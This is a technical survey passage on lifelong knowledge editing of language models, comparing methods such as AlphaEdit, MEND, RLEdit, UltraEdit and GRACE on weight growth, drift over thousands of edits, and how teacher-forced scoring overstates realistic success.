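| Method | Largest possible growth after $t$ edits |
|---|---|
| No record of earlier keys | proportional to $t$ |
| Record of earlier keys | proportional to $1 + \log t$ |
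| Batch-equivalent | constant |

The proofs assume that the gap $r$ between the wanted and the current value is at most a constant $C_r$ in length, that keys have a limited length, and that the edits spread over all directions. Without a record, each edit can change the weights by at most a fixed amount, so the total change is at most proportional to $t$. With a record, the matrix $A_t$ grows in proportion to $t$ and the $t$-th change shrinks like $1/t$. The total is then at most proportional to $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/t$, a sum that is no more than $1 + \log t$, or about 10 after 10,000 edits. The batch solution divides the combined contribution of all $t$ edits by a matrix that also grows like $t$, so its bound stays constant.

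The assumption about the gaps accounts for the disagreement. Suppose that $\|r\| \le C_r$ holds in the feedback equation. Since $v_{new} = v_{old} + r$,

$$\|v_{new}\|^2 - \|v_{old}\|^2 \le 2C_r\|v_{old}\| + C_r^2$$

The old value $v_{old} = Wk$ grows at most in proportion to $\|W\|$, so each edit adds at most a multiple of $\|W\|$, plus a constant, to the squared norm. The norm can therefore grow at most linearly. For it to grow exponentially, each edit must increase the squared norm in proportion to $\|W\|^2$, which is possible only if the gaps keep getting longer as the matrix grows. The measurements by Liu, Zhu and colleagues imply that the gaps do get longer.

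Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their linear and logarithmic bounds can grow with the weights when a model is close to collapse. The bounds therefore describe the period before the feedback sets in, and can't rule it out.

A rough calculation suggests that a record of earlier keys helps even if the gaps grow with the matrix. Suppose each gap is at most proportional to $\|W\|$. Without a record, every edit can enlarge the matrix by a fixed percentage, so it can grow exponentially. With a record, the $t$-th edit can enlarge it by a factor of at most $1 + c/t$ for some constant $c$. For $c = 1$, the first $t$ factors multiply to $t + 1$, so growth is at most linear. This fits the finding that AlphaEdit lasts much longer than MEMIT but still fails in some models.

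In the batch-equivalent method, the gaps in the formula come from the original model, so edits can't lengthen them and the assumption holds. The weights did stay fairly stable in Qwen3-8B. Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, the weight norm rose by 25% in layer 4 and by 12% or less in the other four edited layers. But fresh targets don't always lead to runaway growth. They worked well in the multi-layer test that rebuilt the weights from the original matrix each time.

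The exponential law rests on relations fitted to the measurements, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for every sequence of edits. It describes the average trend, and individual edits can depart from it widely. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues saw the norm rise at every step when they edited Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. With single edits, Liu, Liu and colleagues saw it rise and fall, especially in GPT-J.

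### Targets that allow for partial edits

A further source of error is that soft insertion covers a different fraction of the gap for each fact. With a record of earlier keys, that fraction becomes

$$\beta = \frac{\rho}{1 + \rho}, \qquad \rho = k^T(C_0 + K_pK_p^T)^{-1}k$$

In the two-edit example, the second edit closes 2/3 of its gap without a record and 3/5 with one. Protecting more keys therefore makes new edits harder to write.

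*MetaKE* measured $\rho$ for 500 edits. The 95th percentile of $\rho$ was 49 times the 5th percentile on zsRE, and four to five times on CounterFact. Despite these differences, the usual search for a target applies the same penalty to every fact, so some targets may be too weak to take effect and others too large for the layer to reach.

MetaKE corrects the targets before making the edit. It starts with the usual target and calculates the weight change that AlphaEdit's formula would make in the last edited layer. It then runs the model with this trial change and measures how well the model has learned the new fact and how much unrelated predictions have changed. It combines these measurements into a loss and uses the gradient to adjust the target. After 15 rounds, MetaKE passes the final target to the ordinary editor, which changes all the chosen layers.

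Using only the last layer saves a lot of computation but makes the gradient approximate. In a test of 100 edits, the approximate gradient pointed in broadly the same direction as the exact one 96% of the time.

These are the scores for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits in batches of 100:

| | CounterFact efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | zsRE efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
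| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 86.2 | 77.2 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 32.7 |
| AlphaEdit with BLUE | 99.9 | 97.6 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 91.9 | 32.1 |
| MetaKE | 100.0 | 98.0 | 78.8 | 96.8 | 92.5 | 33.1 |

MetaKE improves clearly on AlphaEdit, especially in generalisation, but only slightly on BLUE, which computes separate changes for the first and last of the chosen layers. The feedback from the trial edit seems to matter. When the trial edit was kept but its gradient was blocked from reaching the target, efficacy and generalisation on zsRE fell back to AlphaEdit's level.

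The tests of general ability stopped at 3,000 edits, when the model was still stable, so it isn't clear how much MetaKE delays collapse. MetaKE may also be awkward to combine with norm anchors, because it adjusts the length and direction of each target to suit the fact, and an anchor would then reset the length.

### How long does AlphaEdit last?

Published limits for AlphaEdit range from less than 2,000 edits to more than 20,000. All of these results come from CounterFact:

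| Study | Model | Edits per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | failed by about 2,000 edits |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 | overall score 60 or less at 4,000 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | GPT-J | 1 | overall score 60 or less at 17,000 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | efficacy still 84.6% after 20,877 |
| Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 100 | overall score 61.9 after 10,000 |
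| Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 100 | overall score 56.7 after 10,000 |

Results differ greatly between models, even within one study. Batch size probably matters too, since the editor solves for all the edits in a batch together, so 10,000 edits in batches of 100 need only 100 weight changes. The studies also use different measures. Liu, Liu and colleagues count only the most probable answer, while the other two studies use the usual CounterFact comparison, on which even a badly damaged model scores about 50.

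AlphaEdit doesn't consistently outperform MEMIT. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, AlphaEdit had the higher overall score in Llama-3-8B (61.9 against 50.1), but MEMIT scored higher in Llama-2-7B (67.9 against 56.7) and GPT-2 XL (74.2 against 69.2).

The number of edits a model can take before it fails also depends on the dataset. With AlphaEdit, GPT-J failed after 17,000 edits on CounterFact but still had an efficacy of 86% after 19,086 edits on zsRE. On MQuAKE, where answers require several steps of reasoning, AlphaEdit's accuracy in a long run peaked at 19% and fell below 5% after 1,400 edits.

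The order of the edits can determine whether a model stays usable. Liu, Zhu and colleagues sorted 4,000 CounterFact edits by the size of the change MEMIT would need to make each one in the original Llama-3-8B. After 1,500 AlphaEdit edits, the overall score was 82.8 when the small changes came first and 54.7 when the large ones did. With a norm anchor, the scores were 84.9 with small changes first and 87.7 with large ones first. Without an anchor, a developer who starts with the edits that need the largest changes could reach AlphaEdit's limit much sooner than a benchmark in its default order would suggest.

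## Why do learned editors fail as the model changes, and can training fix it?

A learned editor such as MEND trains on gradients from the original model, but after it has made some edits, the gradients it receives come from a changed model. Its weight changes then become less accurate, and each inaccurate change moves the model further from the one the editor was trained on. Training on whole sequences of edits largely fixes this for edits like those in the training set. But UltraEdit, which has no trained network, does about as well by continually rescaling the gradients.

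### How drift builds on itself

For each token, MEND's input is a key $u$ and a gradient $\delta$, both of which depend on the model's current weights. An edit to one layer changes the hidden states that later layers receive, which changes their keys. It also changes the model's predictions, which changes the gradients. But MEND still rescales both vectors using fixed statistics from its training edits.

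If a few poor edits make the model worse at predicting the answers it should give, the gradients that MEND's network takes as input may become three times as large. The network adds a learned correction to its input, so a larger input tends to produce a larger output. If the keys also triple, the weight change becomes about nine times as large, because it is a product of the transformed gradient and the transformed key. This larger change does more damage to the model, and the next gradients differ even more from those MEND was trained on.

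The gradients can also change direction, which rescaling can't correct. MEND never learns to recover from these changes, because every step of its training starts from the unedited model. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned editors tend to fail after about 100 edits.

### 8,000 edits to three models

Li and colleagues made 8,000 edits to each of three models, in 400 batches of 20, and tested all the edits at the end. They used zsRE and FEVER, a dataset of claims that the model has to judge true or false. Half of the FEVER edits have "true" as their target and half have "false". The table shows efficacy:

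| Editor | FEVER: Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | zsRE: Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.0 | 50.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND, retrained during the run | 10.4 | 50.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN | 0.0 | 94.6 | 16.7 | 9.9 | 46.6 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN, retrained during the run | 5.7 | 88.3 | 17.7 | 12.2 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| DAFNet | 31.3 | 20.8 | 4.9 | 22.0 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
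| AlphaEdit | 94.2 | 94.4 | 32.7 | 86.8 | 81.2 | 0.0 |
| RLEdit | 95.3 | 95.4 | 89.0 | 89.4 | 84.4 | 71.1 |

MEND failed on all three models. Its 50.9% on FEVER with Gemma-2-9B is about what a model would score if it output the same verdict for every claim. With the other two models, MEND scored zero on all three measures, so those models had apparently stopped producing usable verdicts.

MALMEN's results are harder to explain. It kept 94.6% of its FEVER edits in Gemma-2-9B, with a specificity of 68.7%, but almost none in Llama-3-8B. The number of separate weight changes may partly explain the difference. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used MALMEN to make 20,000 FEVER edits to the same Llama model in batches of 100, with an efficacy of 95.0%. That run had more than twice as many edits but only half as many weight changes. On zsRE, however, MALMEN's efficacy was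 only 3.9% even with larger batches.

DAFNet, a learned editor designed for sequences of edits, adds an auxiliary network that combines information from the different facts in a sequence. It kept more edits than MEND in Llama-3-8B, but still lost most of them. Li and colleagues had trained it on zsRE and CounterFact but not FEVER, yet it did even worse on zsRE than on FEVER, so unfamiliar data can't be its main problem.

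### Why retraining on the edited model isn't enough

Li and colleagues retrained MEND and MALMEN on the current model, and efficacy rose by about ten points at most. For MALMEN on FEVER with Gemma-2-9B, it fell by six points. These results suggest that being out of date is not the editors' only problem, since retraining should otherwise have helped a great deal.

Their results table says the editors were retrained for each new edit, but their appendix says they were retrained every three batches, or 60 edits. Even with the longer interval, an editor would never be more than 60 edits out of date, so outdated editors can't be the whole cause of the failure.

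Retraining the editor also can't undo existing damage to the model. MEND's locality loss compares the model's predictions before and after an edit, so an editor retrained on a damaged model learns to preserve the damaged predictions. The training losses don't include earlier edits, so the retrained editor may overwrite them.

Retraining also raised MEND's average time per FEVER edit from 0.9 to 6.1 seconds, which removes much of a learned editor's speed advantage.

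### Training on whole sequences

RLEdit, the editor that Li and colleagues propose, keeps the general design of MEND and MALMEN but lets the model drift during training. A training round works like this:

1. Start from the original model and draw a sequence of training edits.
2. Compute the gradient for the next edit or batch on the current model, pass it through the editor network, and apply the resulting weight change.
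3. Measure how well the new model answers rewordings of the latest edits and of edits from the previous ten steps, and how far its predictions on unrelated prompts have moved from the original model's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the sequence without resetting the model.
5. Add up the losses and adjust the editor network to reduce the total.

In symbols, the network minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\ \sum_{i=t-k}^{t}\mu^{t-i}\left(L_{e,i} + \lambda L_{loc,i}\right) + \eta\,\|\Delta_t\|^2\right]$$

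where $L_{e,i}$ and $L_{loc,i}$ are the editing and locality losses for the edits of step $i$, measured on the model after step $t$, and $\Delta_t$ is the weight change. Li and colleagues set $k = 10$ and $\mu = 0.95$, so edits from ten steps ago still count about 60% as much as new ones. The last term penalises large weight changes.

This training method is described as reinforcement learning, with the editor network as the agent, the language model as its environment, each weight change as an action, and the negative loss as the reward. In practice, training uses ordinary backpropagation. The main difference from MEND is that the model keeps its earlier edits from one step to the next.

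Sequence training also accounts for nearly all of the benefit. In a test with 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, removing sequence training lowered efficacy from 88.7% to 0.6%. Removing either the recent edits or the size penalty from the loss changed efficacy by less than 0.1 points. However, generalisation fell from 83.9% to 81.2% without the recent edits. Li and colleagues also applied their training procedure to MEND and MALMEN, and report average score improvements of 23% and 52%, respectively.

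### What RLEdit gained

After the 8,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, RLEdit's main advantage over AlphaEdit was in specificity:

| Llama-3-8B | FEVER efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | zsRE efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 94.2 | 94.1 | 25.6 | 86.8 | 81.5 | 29.1 |
| RLEdit | 95.3 | 93.6 | 70.4 | 89.4 | 87.3 | 44.8 |

In Mistral-7B, where AlphaEdit collapsed on zsRE, RLEdit still had an efficacy of 71.1%. After 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, RLEdit's efficacy was 91.4%, compared with 77.7% for AlphaEdit.

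As in MALMEN's original tests, these specificity scores measure how often the edited model gives the expected answer, not how often its answer stays the same. Ma and colleagues also tested the unedited Llama model, which gave the expected answer to only 0.3% of the unrelated FEVER claims and 38.9% of the unrelated zsRE questions, both lower than RLEdit's scores. The edits probably taught the model the answer format, especially on FEVER, where the answer must be a particular label. A FEVER specificity of 70% therefore shows that the edited model can still judge other claims in the required format, but it is little evidence of whether the model's earlier behaviour survived.

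RLEdit compares less favourably on CounterFact, which tests neighbouring facts. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, its generalisation was 62.4% and its specificity 52.4%, compared with 94.2% and 67.9% for AlphaEdit. These figures use the easier CounterFact comparison. After 10,000 edits, RLEdit matched AlphaEdit's efficacy of about 80% but still trailed it on generalisation and specificity.

Li and colleagues report that RLEdit takes 0.22 seconds per edit, including training, while AlphaEdit takes 6.2 seconds. At those rates, 8,000 edits take half an hour with RLEdit and almost 14 hours with AlphaEdit. But RLEdit needs many examples, so Li and colleagues had to set aside at least half of each dataset for training. They also found that training became unstable and often failed when a sequence had very many small batches, while very large batches needed a lot of memory.

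RLEdit's training and test edits came from separate parts of the same dataset. The results therefore show that an editor can learn to handle model drift, but not how well it works when users request a different kind of edit.

### UltraEdit replaces training with running statistics

UltraEdit, from Gu and colleagues, is close to MALMEN without the trained network. For each edit, it takes the key $h$ and the output gradient $v$ at the answer's position, joins them into one vector $z$, and rescales every component:

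$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The difference from MEND's fixed statistics is that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change as the edits arrive. If UltraEdit has already processed $N$ edits and a new batch contains $n$, the mean becomes

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{n}{N+n}\,(\bar{z} - \mu)$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average for the new batch. A similar rule updates $\sigma$. In the earlier example, if the gradients stay three times as large, the running $\sigma$ rises too, and the rescaled value gradually moves from 3 back towards 1.

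UltraEdit then splits $\tilde z$ into $\tilde h$ and $\tilde v$, sets the desired output change to $-\eta\,\|\tilde h\|^2\,\tilde v$, and finds one weight change for the whole batch:

$$\Delta = D H^T (HH^T + I)^{-1}$$

The columns of $H$ are the original keys, and the columns of $D$ are the desired output changes. This is MALMEN's least-squares formula with $\lambda = 1$. UltraEdit needs no training edits, no search for a target value and no record of individual edits.

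The running average weights all past edits equally, so it responds more slowly as edits accumulate. After 19,900 edits, a new batch of 100 moves the mean only 0.5% of the way towards the batch's average. This slowing response suits gradual drift better than a sudden change in the kind of edit.

### Results after 17,000 to 20,000 edits

Ma and colleagues compared UltraEdit with several other editors and with their own improved version, StableEdit. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 20,000 edits from zsRE or about 17,000 from WikiBigEdit, which contains real changes to Wikidata. All the edits came in batches of 100:

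| Editor | zsRE efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | WikiBigEdit efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.8 | 35.8 | 38.9 | 24.9 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| MALMEN | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 81.2 | 26.3 | 63.2 | 54.7 | 20.2 |
| RLEdit | 91.1 | 89.6 | 41.4 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 37.2 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 87.4 | 49.5 | 79.6 | 73.5 | 48.5 |
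| StableEdit | 90.6 | 88.4 | 48.2 | 81.2 | 76.0 | 45.2 |

UltraEdit, which needs no training, was about as effective as RLEdit on zsRE and more effective on WikiBigEdit. It took 0.07 seconds per edit, a third of RLEdit's time. For long sequences of edits, an editor with no trained network evidently works much better than one trained only on the unedited model.

Gu and colleagues tested UltraEdit on a much longer sequence of edits from UltraEditBench, a dataset of more than two million edits that they built from Wikidata. After two million edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraEdit still had an efficacy of 83.5% and a generalisation score of 79.1%.

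### Does the normalisation do the work?

RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit all use running statistics. Ma and colleagues call this lifelong normalisation and consider it essential to these editors' stability, and their theory gives a plausible reason.

Each edit's gradient has a part shared by all edits and a part specific to that edit. Suppose the shared part has length 0.1 and the specific part has length 1. Over 10,000 edits, the specific parts add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ if they are all perpendicular. The shared parts all point the same way, so they add up to a vector of length 1,000. Without a correction, the editor would therefore mostly push the model in one direction that has little to do with any particular fact. Subtracting the running mean removes most of the shared part, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps the steps from growing as the gradients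 grow.

If the steps stay small, the model changes slowly and the statistics remain accurate, which helps keep the next steps small. This is the opposite of the feedback that ruins MEND. It may also explain why later edits worked better when Ma and colleagues ran the whole sequence than when they started halfway through, since the statistics in the full run already rested on thousands of examples by that point.

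Their measurements agree with the theory. In GPT-J, successive weight changes from UltraEdit and StableEdit were almost perpendicular, whereas those from fine-tuning were not. In Llama-3-8B, the weight changes from both editors stayed about the same size or shrank, while AlphaEdit's grew steadily. The proofs assume that all edits come from one distribution and that the drift in the gradients fades over time.

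The tests that remove normalisation are less convincing than they look. Without it, UltraEdit's average efficacy on 20,000 zsRE edits to three models fell from 84.5% to 36.15%, which is also the unedited models' average according to Ma and colleagues' figures. The edits therefore had no effect, rather than damaging the models. StableEdit without normalisation also left Mistral-7B at its original 39.1% on WikiBigEdit.

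The likely reason is step size. StableEdit's learning rate is only one or two millionths, and the gradients it uses typically have a standard deviation of 0.01 or less. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore enlarges each step at least a hundredfold, and an editor that skips the division hardly changes the weights. Testing whether normalisation prevents collapse would require removing it and raising the learning rate to compensate.

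In a more informative test, Gu and colleagues kept the normalisation but stopped updating its statistics during editing. Efficacy fell to 1.1% and specificity to 0.1%. This time the models did collapse, so up-to-date statistics matter. However, the frozen statistics presumably came from the first batch, which would make them based on few examples as well as out of date, and the test can't separate the two problems.

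Normalisation isn't enough either. Ma and colleagues count MEND and MALMEN among the editors that use it, and attribute their failures to networks trained for an earlier version of the model.

### What StableEdit adds

StableEdit makes two changes to UltraEdit. It starts with 2,000 extra edits to collect reliable statistics, and it accounts for correlations between the components of the gradient. If two rescaled components have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 19 times as large in the direction where both rise together as in the direction where one rises and the other falls. UltraEdit does not correct this imbalance, but StableEdit does by multiplying the gradient by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the full covariance matrix, which makes the variance equal in all directions.

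On WikiBigEdit with Mistral-7B, StableEdit's efficacy was 78.9%. It fell to 77.0% without the extra edits and to 75.1% without the correction for correlations. StableEdit's improvements over UltraEdit are modest and don't appear in every model. On Qwen2.5-7B, its efficacy was four points lower than UltraEdit's after about 17,000 WikiBigEdit edits, but six points higher after 500,000.

The initial edits don't need to resemble the later ones closely. Ma and colleagues replaced them with false medical facts before editing Mistral-7B on zsRE and FEVER, and the scores changed by only 0.4 points on average. This is a fairly mild test of edit-distribution shift, because the medical edits made up 9% of the examples behind the final statistics.

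### Training on one dataset and editing on another

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *TamEdit*. They trained a learned editor on CounterFact and used it for zsRE and FEVER edits, so the editor had to handle unfamiliar data as well as a changing model.

TamEdit differs from RLEdit in what it trains and when it measures the result. Its network takes the model's hidden state for an edit prompt and produces a low-rank change to one layer. For every new batch, TamEdit first adapts this network to the requested edits with three gradient steps. Meta-training optimizes the network's starting weights for how well this adaptation works throughout a sequence of batches.

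Tian and colleagues built 500 training sequences, each with up to 100 batches of up to 100 edits. They scored the model at the end of each sequence on rewordings of that sequence's edits and on prompts about other subjects, including neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. This score can include edits from the whole sequence, whereas RLEdit's covers edits from only the last ten steps.

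They repeated Li and colleagues' test of 8,000 edits and took RLEdit's scores from the original paper:

| | FEVER efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | zsRE efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RLEdit | 95.3 | 93.6 | 70.4 | 89.4 | 87.3 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, TamEdit | 95.5 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 51.4 |
| Mistral-7B, RLEdit | 89.0 | 88.3 | 73.6 | 71.1 | 67.4 | 27.4 |
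| Mistral-7B, TamEdit | 89.3 | 88.5 | 76.3 | 72.6 | 65.4 | 35.3 |

TamEdit matched RLEdit's efficacy and had higher specificity, even though RLEdit had been trained on the datasets it was tested on. This is the best evidence here that a learned editor can handle drift and a change of dataset at the same time. The three gradient steps at editing time may help, because they let the network adjust to each new batch.

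However, they aren't enough without meta-training. In a test with 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, a network that started from random weights reached 51.3% efficacy, compared with 88.1% for the meta-trained one. The choice of training prompts mattered too. When Tian and colleagues scored the training sequences only on rewordings, efficacy fell to 56.3% and specificity from 53.0% to 37.7%.

Training TamEdit took 9.4 hours and 77 GB of GPU memory. For RLEdit, Tian and colleagues measured 69 minutes and 33 GB. They list this training time separately from RLEdit's 0.22 seconds per edit, but Li and colleagues say the 0.22 seconds already includes training. Even if the training time has to be added, RLEdit would finish 8,000 edits in under two hours. TamEdit, at 0.55 seconds per edit, would take almost 11 hours, mostly for training.

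### Choosing the layers for each edit

*HiEdit* keeps RLEdit's training on sequences and adds a network that chooses which half of the candidate layers to change. The network's reward is how much better the result is when only the chosen layers are changed than when all of them are, so it learns to leave out layers whose changes do more harm than good.

The paper applies 8,000 edits one at a time, a harder test than Li and colleagues' because it requires 20 times as many weight changes. RLEdit's efficacy on zsRE was 81.4% in Llama-3-8B and 69.1% in Gemma-2-9B, well below its scores with batches of 20. HiEdit scored 82.1% in both models. It also raised specificity from 42.7% to 48.4% in Llama-3-8B and from 25.2% to 32.4% in Gemma-2-9B.

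The better specificity depends on which layers are changed, not only on changing fewer of them. When the layers were chosen at random during both training and editing, efficacy in Llama-3-8B was still 80.1%, but specificity was only 33.6%. The learned choice therefore does more to protect other knowledge than to make edits succeed. This choice is largely the same across facts, since the network selected layer 13 for more than 88% of 2,000 edits.

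On CounterFact, HiEdit still fails on most edits under the strict measure, which counts only the model's most probable answer. After 8,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B, its efficacy was 31.7%, compared with 27.9% for RLEdit and 11.6% for AlphaEdit. Specificity was 10.8% for both learned editors, HiEdit and RLEdit, half the unedited model's 21.7%.

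## Do edits hold up in realistic use, and what are the alternatives?

High benchmark scores poorly predict how well edits work in realistic use. Edits that score about 96% in the usual tests succeed only about 39% of the time when the model has to write the whole answer, and after 1,000 edits in a row ROME, MEMIT and MEND score close to zero. On a large stream of real changes, putting the new facts in the prompt worked better than these editors, though it slows the model down and can cause errors about related subjects.

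### How scoring gives away the answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Many editing studies instead score answers using teacher forcing. They feed the model the correct earlier tokens, regardless of what it would have generated, and check whether it predicts each next one.

Suppose the correct answer is a four-token name, and an edited model gets the first token wrong but would get the other three right if given the correct preceding tokens. Teacher forcing supplies those tokens, so the model scores 75%. When the model generates the answer itself, it continues from the wrong first token and may well name someone else.

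Teacher forcing also hides whatever the model would have written after the right answer, because scoring ends with the answer's last token. It would give full marks to one edited model that wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over when asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, and to another that wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when the right answer was "April 1st".

### From 96% to 39%

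In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit to test model editing. It contains 19,249 questions, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?", from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, and reloaded the original model before every edit.

They scored each edit in two ways. The conventional score used the bare question, teacher forcing and the share of matching tokens. For the realistic score, they put instructions before the question, let the model write until it stopped, and had another language model judge the answer. The table shows efficacy on QAEdit, with the conventional score first:

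| Editor | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.5 → 58.5 | 84.5 → 55.5 | 98.7 → 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 → 55.2 | 85.0 → 56.3 | 96.7 → 64.9 |
| MEND | 94.2 → 33.3 | 90.3 → 54.4 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 → 61.1 | 100.0 → 56.2 | 100.0 → 56.0 |
| WISE | 99.8 → 21.6 | 97.9 → 2.4 | 91.0 → 12.1 |
| GRACE | 98.3 → 1.2 | 99.1 → 1.8 | 99.9 → 1.8 |

(ROME here is the corrected version, R-ROME. WISE, like GRACE, keeps its edits in an added memory.)

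Little of the drop comes from harder questions, since the same change in scoring lowered the average from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

Yang and colleagues then varied the parts of the scoring separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8B. In this table, each row adds one realistic condition to those above it:

| Condition added | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | WISE | GRACE |
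|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (conventional scoring) | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| The model writes its own answer | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| A language model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

The last condition did the most harm for every editor except GRACE. That makes sense for ROME and MEMIT, because their search for a target only makes the new object likely and doesn't make the model stop after it. Some of the extra text contradicts the answer, though the condition may be a little strict, since a user might forgive a right answer followed by rambling.

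### A thousand edits in a row

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another and evaluated them with the realistic score. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, no model answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. The two models where MEND could run answered none correctly after its edits. Fine-tuning kept 23% to 53% of its edits, but its specificity was 20% or less.

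MEMIT did better with larger batches, and best with all 1,000 edits in a single batch, but no editor in the batch tests reached 30%.

AlphaEdit was not in that comparison, and it holds up better. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) made 1,000 single edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit's efficacy was 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% when the model wrote its own answers. The gap was much wider on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (98.6% against 20.1%). It would be useful to have both scores for RLEdit and UltraEdit, which did well in the long runs described earlier.

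### Facts that should change with the edit

MQuAKE's multi-step questions test whether a model applies an edit to related facts, such as the birthplace of a country's new prime minister. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *TASK Memory*, gave Qwen3-8B the new facts in different ways and asked it 600 such questions:

| How the model got the new facts | Right answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.8% | 27.5% |
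| Weight edit | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Note in the prompt | 69.0% | 6.5% |
| Both | 76.8% | 3.2% |

The weight edit, a close relative of ROME, made the model answer 95% of the edited prompts on CounterFact correctly. So the edit can write facts, but the model rarely uses them as a step towards something else. It used them more often when it also had the notes, which raised accuracy by almost eight points.

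In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on small models trained on artificial facts. The models answered two-step questions, which lead from one entity through a second to a third. Niu edited the first fact to lead to a different second entity, then checked whether the final answer changed to match.

The edit spread in at most 3% of cases in ordinary transformers, but in 71% to 96% in models with a shared memory that later layers read again. In models that ran the same layers several times without such a memory, it spread in 4% to 30%. Niu concludes that an edit spreads when the model has one place to look up a fact and returns to it whenever the fact is needed. Niu doesn't claim that this holds for large language models, but it would explain why ROME-style edits do so badly on MQuAKE.

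Keeping edits outside the weights doesn't make them carry over to related facts. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that if GRACE changes a model's answer for the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer for the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

### Damage to general ability and refusals

Jung and colleagues ran general tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after a long sequence of edits. Winogrande tests common sense with two choices per question, and ARC tests science, usually with four. SQuAD asks questions about a passage, and IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions:

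| | Winogrande | ARC | SQuAD | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 74.8 | 80.2 | 50.3 | 53.2 |
| R-ROME | 51.4 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 22.9 |
| MEMIT | 50.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 18.4 |
| WISE | 73.8 | 77.8 | 12.9 | 20.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 71.6 | 77.2 | 65.4 | 48.1 |
| GRACE | 74.8 | 80.2 | 50.3 | 53.2 |

After edits with R-ROME or MEMIT, the model did no better than guessing on the two multiple-choice tests. After edits with WISE, its scores on those tests barely changed, but it lost most of its ability to answer questions about a passage or follow instructions, so the multiple-choice tests alone aren't enough to detect the damage.

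Neither these tests nor the usual specificity prompts, which are harmless factual questions, measure whether an edited model still refuses harmful requests. The loss of instruction-following suggests that refusals could be lost too, since models learn both after pretraining. A developer who edits a released model would need to test refusals separately.

Hartvigsen and colleagues cite *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, a 2023 study by Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, as evidence that edited models are "deeply fragile".

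### Correcting errors as they appear

Benchmarks usually supply a list of edits in advance. Hartvigsen and colleagues instead ran models on streams of inputs and made an edit only when the model got something wrong.

One stream consisted of US Supreme Court documents that a small BERT model had to sort into 11 topics. The model had learned from cases decided between 1946 and 1982. The rules for assigning topics changed over the years, and the researchers added some further label changes of their own, so accuracy on the later cases was only 55%. Another stream used zsRE questions and a small T5 model. The table shows how well each model did at the end on the inputs it had been edited on, and on a test set from its original task:

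| | zsRE: edits | Original questions | Court: edits | Older cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 31 | 72 | 55 | 99 |
| MEND | 27 | 25 | 27 | 19 |
| Fine-tuning | 82 | 56 | 52 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning, with retraining on past edits | 99 | 27 | 83 | 67 |
| GRACE | 96 | 69 | 82 | 81 |

MEND left both models worse than no editing. GRACE had the best balance, but the court model still scored 18 points lower on older cases, even though its weights never changed. The lookup must have applied some corrections to cases that didn't need them.

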